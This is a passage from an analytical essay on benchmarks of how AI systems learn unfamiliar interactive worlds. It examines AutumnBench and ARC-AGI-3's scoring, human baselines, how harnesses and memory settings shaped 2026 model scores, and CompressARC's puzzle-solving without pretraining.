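| Claude Opus 4.6 (added later) | 44.2 | 19.8 | 55.8 | 39.9 |
| o3 | 27.9 | 22.2 | 32.6 | 27.5 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30.2 | 9.5 | 34.9 | 25.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.6 | 20.3 | 14.0 | 19.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.6 | 11.6 | 20.9 | 19.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 19.5 | 7.7 | 20.9 | 15.7 |

Warrier and colleagues based the human figure on the 80th percentile of the 20 scores on each problem, rather than the average, because online participants vary a lot in effort. If a problem is scored only as right or wrong, five correct attempts out of 20 are enough for full marks. The high scores can also come from different people on different problems, so there may be nobody who scored 90.2%. The gap between a typical participant and a model is therefore probably smaller than the reported gap, though it would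 have to shrink a great deal to disappear.

### What a score on AutumnBench can hide

A program that chose its actions at random for up to 1,000 steps reached the planning goal 39.9% of the time on average, more often than any of the original five models. The comparison is unfair to the models because their complete histories averaged at most about 65,000 tokens, too few to describe a thousand 16-by-16 grids. But the random program's success means that reaching a goal is weak evidence of understanding an environment without a count of the steps taken.

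The change-detection scores have a similar problem. A player earns 1 for reporting the right step or the one just before it, and 0 for reporting any earlier step. A player who reports step $t$ when the change first showed at an earlier step $t^{*}$ earns

$$\frac{1.377}{1 - r e^{-r}} - 1.178, \qquad r = \frac{t}{t^{*}}$$

Reporting a step twice as late as the correct one earns a score of 0.71, and even an extremely late report earns about 0.2. Random play triggered the change within 1,000 steps with an average probability of 0.80. A program that played at random for 1,000 steps and then reported the last one would therefore score at least 16% on average, higher than three of the original five models scored. A model that reports changes too readily can score lower than this program even if it understands the world better.

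A player can learn the rules and still score low. Warrier and colleagues wrote a program that had the actual code of each world and could simulate it 10,000 times per problem, yet it scored significantly below people in all three types of task. When planning, for example, it looked at most ten steps ahead, so it couldn't reach more distant goals. A model that had learned all the rules might fail for similar reasons.

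The wording of the prompt also affects scores. The researchers tried three alternative prompts on the tasks from eight of the worlds. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 26% with the original prompt but only 6% with one produced by Anthropic's own tool for improving prompts. The differences for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were at most 7 percentage points. The eight worlds have only 24 tasks, so chance may explain part of Claude's drop. Differences of a few points between models therefore mean little, but no prompt brought any model close to the human score.

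### Resets as experiments

Records of the exploration phase help explain why people did well. People reset all 43 worlds at least once, while Claude 4 Sonnet never reset 31 of them. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had just done. Warrier and colleagues compared the actions just before and just after each reset by finding the longest sequence that appeared in both, allowing for gaps. On average, this sequence covered 64% of the actions for people and 19% to 36% for the models.

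Repeating the same moves with one change is a simple controlled experiment. If a block moves when you press left, left, up but not when you press left, left, down, the last key probably made the difference. The researchers suggest that people used resets this way, but acknowledge that their evidence is only a correlation. They would have to encourage or prevent resets to find out whether resets improve learning.

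People also waited more often than the models, partly because of the interface. The human version ran at three to eight frames a second and recorded a wait whenever the person did nothing, while the models had unlimited time and had to choose to wait.

Even so, failing to wait can mislead a player. In one world, a blue cell moves by itself, partly at random. Claude 4 Sonnet pressed the right arrow, saw the cell move left, and concluded that the controls were reversed. It recorded no use of the "do nothing" action in its notes from the exploration phase, though this action could have shown that the cell moves by itself. It noticed this only during the test, when it saw the cell move without any input in the recording.

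Warrier and colleagues also measured what share of each world's rules came into effect at least once while the player explored. The average was 92.5% for people, 82.5% for Claude 4 Sonnet, and between 69% and 78% for the other four models. Four of the five models scored significantly higher in worlds where more of the rules had come into effect. But Claude 4 Sonnet scored only 25.6%, even though more than four-fifths of the rules came into effect while it explored. Much of its difficulty must therefore have come from interpreting or using the evidence rather than collecting it. With the blicket machine, DeepSeek-R1 had more difficulty collecting evidence than interpreting or using it.

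### Counting every action

AutumnBench measures what a player has learned by the end of exploration but not sample efficiency, so a player who needs 5,000 actions to understand a world can score as well as one who needs 20. *ARC-AGI-3* counts every action from the player's first contact with a game, including those used to work out the controls and the goal.

It contains 135 games, played on the 64 by 64 grid described earlier. Nothing changes between turns. Each game has at least six levels, and the player must finish each one to reach the next. The first level is an easy tutorial that shows how the game responds. Later levels require the player to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

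The designers tried to prevent wins by luck. They ran random players for up to a million steps and required that random play win a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts. They made exceptions for tutorials, and random play wins the first level of the game LS20 once in 355 attempts. Even so, the games are much harder to win by luck than AutumnBench's planning tasks, where random play reached nine of the 43 goals every time.

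The designers compared solution programs to keep the games distinct and tried to avoid similarities with existing video games. The games could still resemble something in a model's training data, especially if a developer has trained the model on games designed to look like them.

The foundation therefore keeps most of the games private. It published 25 as a demonstration and reserved 55 for testing commercial models and 55 for its competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly use different mechanics, so practising on the public ones should help less. The foundation calls the set for commercial models "semi-private" because those models run on their developers' computers, which creates a small risk that the games will leak. It never reports scores on the public games as official results. To show how little those scores mean, it released a program that gets 100%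 by replaying people's moves.

### How the score works

The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE. Suppose the human baseline for level $l$ of game $e$ is $h_{l,e}$ actions, and an agent finishes the level in $a_{l,e}$. According to the formula in *ARC-AGI-3*, its score for the level is

$$S_{l,e} = \Big[\min\big(h_{l,e}/a_{l,e},\ 1.15\big)\Big]^2$$

An unfinished level scores zero. The score for a game with $n$ levels, of which the agent finishes the first $k$, is

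$$E_e = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l\,S_{l,e}}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

The right-hand term is an average in which level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. The left-hand term is a limit, so an agent can't make up for unfinished levels by playing the others very efficiently. The total score is the average over all the games.

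For example, suppose an agent matches the baseline on level 1 of a five-level game, takes twice as many actions as the baseline on levels 2 to 4, and fails level 5.

| Level | Weight | Human baseline (actions) | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 25 | 50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 1 |
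| 5 | 5 | 50 | Unfinished | 0 | 0 |

The weights add up to 15, so the agent scores $3.25/15$, or 21.7%. An agent that finishes four of the five levels can score at most $10/15$, or 66.7%, so the limit has no effect here. Without the squaring, the agent would have scored 36.7%.

The foundation squares the ratio because it thinks a player who needs twice as many actions as a person deserves less than half the credit. The forum user momom2 objects in *momom2's shortform* that squaring penalizes below-human performance for no good reason and makes the score informative only near the human level. The foundation does give a reason, but the second objection has some force. An agent that takes four times the baseline number of actions on every level scores 6%. Halving its actions raises the score to 25%, and halving them again raises it to 100%. A steady improvement in efficiency can therefore look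 like a sudden jump in the score.

To save money, the foundation stops a run when the agent has used five times the baseline on a level. It considers the effect on scores negligible, because an agent that slow would earn less than 4% for the level. But the agent also loses the chance to score on later levels, which can greatly lower its total if it starts slowly and then improves. Suppose an agent needs six times the baseline to work out the controls on level 1 of a five-level game, and would then match people on every other level. It would score about 94% without the cut-off, but scores zero with it. Few agents may be this uneven.

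The paper's formula also doesn't match its text. The text and ARC Prize's scoring documentation both cap a level's score at 115%, but the formula applies the cap before squaring, so a level can score up to $1.15^2$, or about 132%. This matters only when an agent beats the baseline on some levels and falls short on others. If an agent reaches the maximum on the first four of five levels and takes twice the baseline number of actions on the last, it scores 96.5% by the formula and 85% by the text. The paper also sets the number of levels at five, although its design rules require at least six.

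### Which people set the baseline?

The foundation changed its baseline shortly after launch. In March 2026, the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, and scores on each level were capped at 100%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. On 14 April, the foundation switched to a median baseline and raised the cap to 115%, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026).

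The new baseline for a level is the median action count among the people who finished it. If an even number finished, it is the higher of the two middle counts. For example, if four people finish a level in 20, 30, 40 and 60 actions, the old baseline is 30 and the new one is 40. An agent that takes 60 actions would have scored 25% in March and 44% after the change.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives the reasons for the two changes. On at least one level, players couldn't tell at the start which route was shortest, so a lucky first choice could set a baseline that skilled players would miss. Under the old limit, a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one would still score below 100%. The two changes raised scores by about half a percentage point for both people and AI systems. That increase is small in absolute terms but large relative to the scores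 of the leading models, which were all below 1% at the time.

The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means only that at least two people, usually out of about ten, finished each game. With ten players, a game that only one person in five could finish would still meet this standard about 62% of the time. The 100% also partly reflects how the foundation chose the final 135 games, since it tried out 414 candidates and revised or dropped those that failed the test.

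In the 25 public games, players finished every level in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried R11L finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished BP35, the game with changing gravity and green supports. Finishing is a strict standard, though, since at least ten of those 14 completed six or more of BP35's nine levels. People probably finish the private games less often, because those games are harder.

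The 42% is also an imperfect measure of ability. Players received about $130 for a 90-minute session and another $5 for each game they finished, so they had a reason to abandon a difficult game and try an easier one. Across all the games tested, including rejected ones, half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six minutes, although players were allowed at least 20 minutes. But the foundation excluded people who rushed through the games with little effort, which probably raised the success rate.

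A typical person would therefore score well below 100%. From the published graphs, momom2 roughly estimates the human average at 40% to 80%. An AI system that scores 50% may be doing about as well as an ordinary first-time player, even though it is well below the baseline.

The baseline is least certain for the later levels, which have the largest weights. Only people who finish a level count towards its baseline, and fewer people finish the later ones. The baseline for BP35's final level comes from the slower of just two people. People who finish the later levels are probably also better players than average, which makes the baseline stricter.

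### What the score leaves out

RHAE doesn't account for how much thinking goes into each move. A person who finishes a game usually takes about eight minutes, whereas an AI system can spend hours on it and simulate thousands of moves before making one. The foundation reports the cost of each run but doesn't include it in the score.

RHAE doesn't count earlier training either. Chollet's formula divides by priors and experience, but RHAE includes only the experience gained during the game. If one system reaches the baseline after training on a million similar games and another reaches it without that training, they get the same score. The foundation says it tries to discount scores that come from training aimed at these games. This is difficult with commercial models because their developers rarely disclose enough about the training data for anyone to check.

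The score also depends on how the evaluators run the model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored much higher when it could keep its earlier reasoning and compress its history. A model with a low score may therefore have learned something but been unable to retain it.

Even the action count mixes learning with carrying out a known solution. Suppose a level takes at least 40 actions once you know what to do, and people spend another 10 learning it, so the baseline is 50. An agent that spends 20 actions learning finishes in 60 and scores 69%. If the level took only 5 actions once you knew what to do, the baseline would be 15, and the same agent would finish in 25 and score 36%. In both cases, the agent needed twice as many actions as people to learn the level. The foundation has estimated the fewest actions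 needed to finish each game once the player understands it. Subtracting that estimate from a player's total would come closer to measuring sample efficiency.

### One score for four abilities

*ARC-AGI-3* is meant to test exploration, modelling, goal-finding and planning, but a single score can't show which of these an agent failed at. Suppose the player must push a red block onto a switch. An agent that never touches the block has explored too little. One that pushes it once and concludes that red blocks only move left has modelled the game wrongly. One that understands how the blocks move but tries to collect them all has mistaken the goal. One that knows what to do but gets the block stuck in a corner has planned badly. All four agents score zero for the level.

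The total score doesn't distinguish a system that is slow from one that often fails. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games. A system could get this score by taking 26% more actions than the baseline on every level of every game, or by matching the baseline in about 63% of the games and failing the first level of all the others. Scores for each level would separate these cases, but they wouldn't show which of the four abilities was lacking.

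AutumnBench separates the abilities somewhat better. It gives players a goal, so they don't have to find one, and its prediction task requires a model of the world but no planning. The share of rules that came into effect gives a rough measure of exploration. But a player may still do badly at planning because they explored too little or misunderstood the rules.

An evaluator could separate the abilities by helping with one at a time. If an agent does much better when told the goal, it had trouble finding the goal. If it improves when given a record of another player's well-chosen actions, as the models did with the blicket machine, it was exploring poorly. If it still fails when told both the rules and the goal, its main difficulty is probably planning.

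## What explains the rise of ARC-AGI-3 scores in 2026?

In March 2026, the best AI systems scored below 1% on the private games in *ARC-AGI-3*. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard test and 99.9% in a second test that used OpenAI's own system for managing the model's memory. The models may have become better at working out rules or at remembering what they had learned, and either would help them learn from a game. But developers may also have trained the models on similar games, or engineers may have written part of the strategy for them, in which case some of the knowledge would have been in place before play began.

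The scores below are for the 55 semi-private games, with the simple harness that the foundation now calls Standard.

| Model | Reported in 2026 | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.16 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7 |

The tests weren't quite identical. According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation reworded the prompt for Opus 4.8 to explicitly invite the model to carry context forward along with its next action. It didn't retest the six earlier models because doing so would have cost about $40,000. The new wording might have raised their scores a little, but Opus 4.8 scored only 1.5% with it. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the foundation had time to test Opus 5 only at High reasoning effort,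 below its maximum.

The rise also looks more sudden than it was because the score squares efficiency and gives later levels more weight. In the runs that Liu and colleagues collected without an elaborate harness, GPT-5.6 Sol finished 48 of the 183 levels in the 25 public games, Opus 5 finished 95 and Astra finished 137. These are single runs on the easier games, but they show fairly steady progress, from about a quarter of the levels to half and then three-quarters.

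ARC Prize's *Results* lists higher scores for later models, including 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 100% for GPT-6.2, all from November 2026. But it lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, not 62.7%, so it seems to show the better result when a model has two. The later scores therefore can't be added to the table above.

### How the early models failed

*Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays of the two models on the public games. ARC Prize wrote a correct strategy for each game, had AI coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. GPT-5.5 normally returned no reasoning, so ARC Prize ran it separately in a mode that encouraged it to explain itself.

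The most common failure was noticing what an action did without working out a general rule. In the game CD82, the player must turn a container and dip it in paint to recreate a pattern. By its fourth step, Opus 4.7 knew which action rotated the container, and by its sixth it had seen that another action poured or dipped the paint. It never connected the two observations, and it scored 0%.

The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 treated LS20, a game about key combinations, as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against bricks. Elsewhere, the models brought up Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Pong. They inferred the rules of the whole game from a resemblance in one part of the screen, then wasted actions testing controls or objects that the game didn't have. Their stored knowledge interfered with learning. People use analogies too, so the analogy itself was not necessarily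 the mistake. The person who took an object in BP35 for a Mario pipe tested the idea and then dropped it.

Finally, a model could finish a level without understanding it. The first level of KA59 was lenient enough that Opus 4.7 finished it in 37 actions while misinterpreting a click as teleporting its character. The second level required the player to match shapes and push them, but the model misread the goal as clicking each target to fill it, and never recovered.

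ARC Prize found that Opus 4.7 tended to settle quickly on a theory that was often wrong, while GPT-5.5 tended to produce more theories, including correct ones, without committing to them. In AR25, which involves mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 named the mirror effect and then went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. Poor memory could produce this behavior as well as poor reasoning, because a player who couldn't remember why the mirror theory had seemed right would also keep starting again.

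### What a model remembers between moves

In July, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored so low and found that, after every action, the harness deleted the private reasoning the model had written before replying. The model could still see its past moves and the brief notes that went with them, but not the plans behind them. When the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. One frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the record could hold only about 42 frames.

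OpenAI's API, the interface through which other software uses its models, has two settings that prevent these losses. One retains the private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting off the oldest part. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and wrote about one-sixth as many tokens. It also finished all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the same public games.

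OpenAI has an interest in showing that its models are better than their scores, but ARC Prize confirmed the effect when it tested Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compacts long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score (%) | Adapter score (%) | Standard cost (thousands of $) | Adapter cost (thousands of $) |
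|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 | 26.1 | 17.3 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 37.3 | 18.1 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 40.7 | 18.8 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 48.1 | 19.3 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 38.2 | 21.3 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 49.8 | 23.5 |

Reported scores varied around the launch. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI's draft for journalists gave 98.6%, while the live announcement gave 99.99%. The draft figure matches the Adapter result at maximum effort. François Chollet put the Standard result at 66% in a post. The table uses the foundation's published figures.

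Reasoning effort made a big difference to scores with the Standard harness and almost none with the Adapter. A model that loses its earlier reasoning has to work out the game again before each move, which takes a lot of reasoning, while a model that keeps it can continue from where it left off. This fits OpenAI's observation that GPT-5.6 Sol spent less time reasoning before each action once it had access to its earlier reasoning.

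Astra did twice as well in the Standard harness with no reasoning as with low reasoning, which seems odd. Perhaps, with hidden reasoning switched off, it did more of its thinking in its visible replies, which the harness carried forward. With the Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% at the same no-reasoning setting, 61 points higher than in the Standard harness. If Astra wrote no hidden reasoning, the Adapter had none to preserve, so most of this advantage must come from how the Adapter handles the history of the game, or from some other difference between the harnesses.

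The replays also suggest that Astra had trouble remembering rules it had already found. Liu and colleagues found that Astra recognised a rule of the game and later drifted away from it in 55 of 221 cases (25%) in the Standard harness and 4 of 132 (3%) in the Adapter. This comparison is uncertain because the Adapter's public records contain less of Astra's reasoning and may miss some drift. But drift was also rare, at about 4% of cases, in three sets of runs with other elaborate harnesses that left much fuller records.

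The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% seems to come mainly from memory. A person who forgot everything but a few written notes after each key press would also do badly at an unfamiliar game, and we wouldn't conclude that they couldn't work out rules. The Adapter gives Astra no information about the games, so the model still has to learn every rule from what it sees. With the Standard harness, it also has to decide what to write down, which ARC Prize thinks a future AGI (artificial general intelligence) should be able to do too.

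Memory and learning are not fully separable, though. Some rules become clear only when the player compares events many moves apart, which requires remembering the earlier one. A learner who has to see something twice also uses more experience in Chollet's formula. Whether this should count against the model depends on whether the model forgot or the harness deleted its memory.

### Rules written as equations

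Better memory settings can't explain the rise in the first table, because every model there used the Standard harness. They also don't explain why Astra did so much better than GPT-5.6 Sol when both had the settings turned on. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, while Astra finished all 183 public levels and scored at least 96.7% on the harder private games.

Part of the improvement appears to be in how the models describe what they see. ARC Prize observed that Opus 4.8 treated the games as objects and systems, while Opus 4.7 had treated them more like pictures. Opus 5 went further and translated games into algebra, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. It was the first model ARC Prize had seen write its own equations for reflections.

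An equation can solve the problem that the foundation found most often in the early replays. Suppose a game contains a mirror at column $m$, so that an object at column $x$ has its reflection at column $2m - x$. A player who has noticed only that the object and its reflection once moved apart knows about one case, but with the equation the player can predict where the reflection will be after any move and plan several moves ahead.

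ARC Prize found that Astra's notes were unusually precise and compact. In the game S5I5, one note read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", which is an ordered plan for moving the parts with colours 8 and 10. Another listed the button coordinates for each operation. In WA30, Astra recorded the turn number, the player's position, the direction the player faced and that the player was carrying nothing. Such notation also helps the model remember in the Standard harness, where it can deliberately keep only its notes. Astra's higher score there may therefore come from finding better rules, recording them better, or both.

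The improvement probably involves more than inferring a rule from examples. ARC-AGI-2, the foundation's older puzzle test, measures that skill by giving a model a few pairs of grids from which it must infer the rule that turns one into the other. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5%, Opus 5 90.4% and Astra 95.0%. Opus 5 was slightly behind GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, although it scored almost four times as much on ARC-AGI-3's games. Models may do well on ARC-AGI-2 partly because its puzzles resemble their training data, so the test could hide real differences. But the games also require a player to choose what to try, combine evidence over hundreds of moves and plan, and the models' scores differ far more on them.

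### Fewer actions than people

Astra also needed little experience. With the Adapter at maximum effort, it took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and averaged 51.7% fewer per level. Since the baseline is a median, Astra used fewer actions than most of the people who finished.

ARC Prize now describes a nearly all-or-nothing pattern, in which a model that has understood a game usually plays it about as efficiently as a person. The foundation had expected people to remain more action-efficient even in games an AI could finish, because the AI might need far more exploration, but this was wrong for the strongest models. The pattern also helps explain Astra's lower score in the Standard harness, where it finished only 12 of the 25 public games and received zero for unfinished levels.

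The action counts are good evidence of sample efficiency during the game. But they leave out thinking time and include actions used to carry out a plan, so some of Astra's advantage may come from planning more carefully after it had learned the rules. A person in a 90-minute session also has a reason to test an idea by acting instead of thinking it through first, which could raise the human action count.

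### Software that builds a model of the game

Some researchers have built more elaborate harnesses that help a language model record what it has learned. Many of these have the model write its theory of the game as a program that predicts the next frame from the current frame and an action. The harness can run the program on moves the model has already made and compare its predictions with the recorded frames. If they differ, a rule is wrong or missing, and the model revises the program. When they match, the model can test plans in the program without using up actions in the real game.

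Liu and colleagues compare three harnesses. Schema has the language model build an executable model of the game. OPINE-World does this too, and also tests particular hypotheses and checks the result by replaying earlier moves. VISTA stores the language model's past observations for later retrieval. The theories about a game can be very exact. In TU93, a maze with patrolling enemies, OPINE-World described one enemy's route as rows 16, 22, 28, 34 and 40, with a round trip of eight moves.

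Astra did something similar in PRO-LONG, a harness in which it could run its own code. For the same maze, it wrote a program to find a path, then added one for combat and one for moving patrols. It wrote a fourth to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize treats this as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because its human testers had no such tools.

These harnesses make a large difference even to older models. With OPINE-World, Opus 4.8 finished 20 of the 25 public games, but it had scored only 1.5% on the private games with the Standard harness. This comparison exaggerates the harness's effect because the private games are harder and OPINE-World's developers could study the public ones. Even so, Opus 4.8 probably could not have finished 20 games without working out unfamiliar rules.

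A harness can also contain strategy that its developers worked out themselves. For *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set. Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87 with a harness from Duke University and 0% without it. On the game BP35, it scored 0% either way. The foundation concluded that the model could perceive the games well enough, and that success with a specially designed harness doesn't carry over to unseen games.

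TR87 shows that perception wasn't the obstacle there, but it doesn't fit well with the conclusion about unseen games. It wasn't one of the three games available to the researchers (LS20, FT09 and VC33), so unless they had seen the variant some other way, the harness did carry over to it, though the failure in BP35 shows that it didn't carry over to every game. The same approach also did well in the foundation's competition, where the winner of ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) was a small open-source model that, much like the Duke system, plays each game by writing and running Python.

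*100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) describes a clearer case of supplied knowledge. An agent using GPT-5.6 wrote manuals for the public games, and Gemini 3.7 Flash then scored 96.42% by learning from them, without having to discover most of the rules itself. A high score on the public games can therefore come from knowledge that another player gathered.

Hand-built strategy is a poor explanation for the scores in the first table, because the Standard harness gives every model the same short prompt, with no tools or advice about the games. It is also a poor explanation for Astra's 99.9%, because the Adapter's two settings are general features for long conversations and contain no instructions for exploring a grid.

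### People and models on the same games

Liu and colleagues studied how people learn the games by asking players to think aloud. They analysed 144 playthroughs in which 64 people finished one of the public games, and compared these with public records from language models. GPT-5.6 Sol helped identify when each player first recognised a rule. The researchers checked 100 of these judgements by hand and found 97 correct.

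| Measure | People | Models with elaborate harnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Average actions between a rule's first effect and the player's recognition of it | 90.8 | 24.4 |
| Average further actions to finish a level after recognising all its main rules | 95.1 | 49.2 |
| Successful playthroughs with a rough, qualitative description of a rule (%) | 50.0 | 14.3 |
| Information-seeking actions that explored without a hypothesis (%) | 40.6 | 10.7 |

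The models seem to recognise rules much sooner than people do, but the study probably exaggerates the difference. The researchers told people that describing their thoughts in detail mattered more than speed. People also don't say everything they think, so they may have understood a rule long before they mentioned it. Models in these harnesses write down their theories as notes and code, which makes it easier to find when they recognised a rule.

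The difference in how players described rules may matter more. One person playing TU93 said that an enemy was following their path and planned to lead it on a detour, but didn't work out how far behind it would be. The models more often recorded exact distances and timings. In a small deterministic game, an exact theory is easy to work out and allows long plans. In a larger or less predictable world, a player may be unable to record every detail, and a rough theory that captures what matters could be more useful. Liu and colleagues suggest building harder games set in such worlds.

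People and models recovered from mistakes at similar rates. People corrected 11 of the 15 false conclusions that the researchers identified, and models in successful runs corrected 451 of 593. Models' written claims are easier to check, so the larger number doesn't mean they were wrong more often. The study included only people who finished their games, and nearly all the models' runs with elaborate harnesses were also successful, so we can learn little from it about how players fail.

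### Did the models train on similar games?

A developer could raise a model's score by generating thousands of games in the style of *ARC-AGI-3* and training the model on successful attempts. The games suit this method because software can detect when a player has finished a level. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that something like this happened with its earlier puzzles, whether by accident or on purpose.

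The developers have disclosed little that would settle the question. In a footnote to *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of the model, OpenAI says that its harness changes two settings to match real-world use and that these changes don't specifically target the benchmark. The footnote doesn't cover which games, if any, were in Astra's training data. The announcement mentions targeted training for professional work but describes no training on games. The foundation's published results for Opus 5 show how the model played, but not what Anthropic trained it on.

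A model that had practised only variations on the public games should do much worse on the private ones. With the Adapter, Astra finished every public level and scored 99.9% on the private set. This indirect evidence makes narrow practice an unlikely explanation, but practice on a very wide range of generated games could have prepared Astra for both sets.

A player who had met many similar games might also guess rules before seeing them work. Liu and colleagues found that people recognised 4.0% of rules before the rules first took effect. All three models did so more often, at 9.3% for Astra in the Standard harness, 11.4% for Opus 5, and between 12.7% and 13.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra anticipated rules less often than the models it outscored, which we would not expect if familiarity with such games were the main cause of its lead. The evidence is weak, because a player can anticipate a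 rule from the look of the first screen, and familiarity could help in other ways, such as by making a rule obvious after one action.

Some other developers caught up quickly. ARC Prize's results page lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% in October, six weeks after Astra. It lists xAI's Grok 4.7 at only 10.05% and an October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.81%. Harnesses that preserve more of a model's reasoning could explain part of the catching up, and so could better general training for long tasks. Several companies may also have begun training on such games once the benchmark became well known, which would produce the same pattern.

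Even if they did, the training could have had two different effects. It could have taught the models so many mechanics that the private games mostly combined familiar ones, in which case the high scores would depend a lot on knowledge retrieval. Or it could have taught them a general way to investigate a game, as a small Gemma model learned to explore bandit problems by imitation. Games that contradict familiar assumptions, which Liu and colleagues also propose, would help distinguish these effects, because stored mechanics would mislead the player while a good method of investigation would still work.

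### Which score counts?

OpenAI's announcement compares Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Opus 5. These scores come from different harnesses, as TNW points out for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparable figure for Astra is 62.7%, which is still about eight times GPT-5.6 Sol's score and twice Opus 5's.

Chollet accepts results from general API settings that are available to all users and weren't developed for *ARC-AGI-3*. He rules out harnesses that were designed to solve the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He also accepts different settings for different companies, even though this could make comparisons unfair, as long as evaluators clearly report the settings and the cost. By this standard, Astra's 99.9% is legitimate but not directly comparable with the earlier scores.

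The foundation has changed its reporting accordingly. In April, *ARC-AGI-3* ruled out harness results on the official leaderboard, but predicted that the best general ideas from harnesses would become part of commercial models, as step-by-step reasoning already had. Since September, the foundation has reported both Standard and Adapter results. The Standard harness is better for comparing models under equal conditions, while the Adapter is closer to how people use Astra and better shows what the model can learn when it is allowed to remember.

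ARC Prize calls Astra a major advance and says it has matched and surpassed people on the benchmark's measure of action efficiency. It does not claim that Astra is AGI, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that evidence for this was lacking. When ARC Prize launched the benchmark, it said that a perfect score wouldn't prove a system was AGI. The foundation's main reservation is that the games are small and closed. Their rules never involve chance, their goals are fixed, and nothing changes while the player is thinking.

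## Can a system have one ability without the other?

GPT-6 Astra knows a great deal and learns small games quickly, so its performance can't show whether either ability depends on the other. Systems with only one of these abilities are better evidence.

A double dissociation, with examples in both directions, would show that a machine can have either ability without the other, but not necessarily that the abilities are separate in language models. To show that, the two systems compared would have to be language models, or the same model before and after someone removed part of it. Comparing an encyclopaedia on a disk, which stores facts but never learns, with a puzzle-solving program might show little about language models.

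### One puzzle and no other data

ARC-AGI-1, the oldest of the foundation's tests, has the same format as ARC-AGI-2 but easier puzzles. The solver infers a rule from a few pairs of grids and applies it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) introduced CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 weights that learns from just the puzzle it is trying to solve.

CompressARC looks for a short description of the puzzle. Its weights start as random numbers, and its input is an array of random noise. From these it produces colours for every cell of every grid, including the missing answer. Over 2,000 steps, an algorithm adjusts the weights and the input to reduce

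$$L = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathcal{N}(\mu,\Sigma)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big) + \text{cross-entropy}$$

The first term measures how much information about this puzzle the input must contain, calculated as the distance between the adjusted input distribution (with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$) and plain noise. The second measures how much more information is needed to correct the colours the network gets wrong in the grids it is given. Neither term includes the missing answer, so the network fills it in with whatever its short description of the other grids implies.

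In one puzzle, light blue lines divide the grid into boxes, and the colour of each side box depends on its direction from the centre (red for up, blue for down, green for right and yellow for left). After 50 steps, CompressARC copied the blue lines into its answer. By step 200 it drew blobs of colour that stopped at the lines, and by step 350 it coloured the side boxes correctly. When Liao and Gu examined the input afterwards, only 4 of its 18 parts still carried information, and these encoded the positions of the lines and a table matching colours to directions. The table must have come from the puzzle, because the network had no other data.

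CompressARC solved 20% of the public evaluation puzzles with two guesses per puzzle. The score is modest, but it is strong evidence that a system can infer some new rules without a large store of facts.

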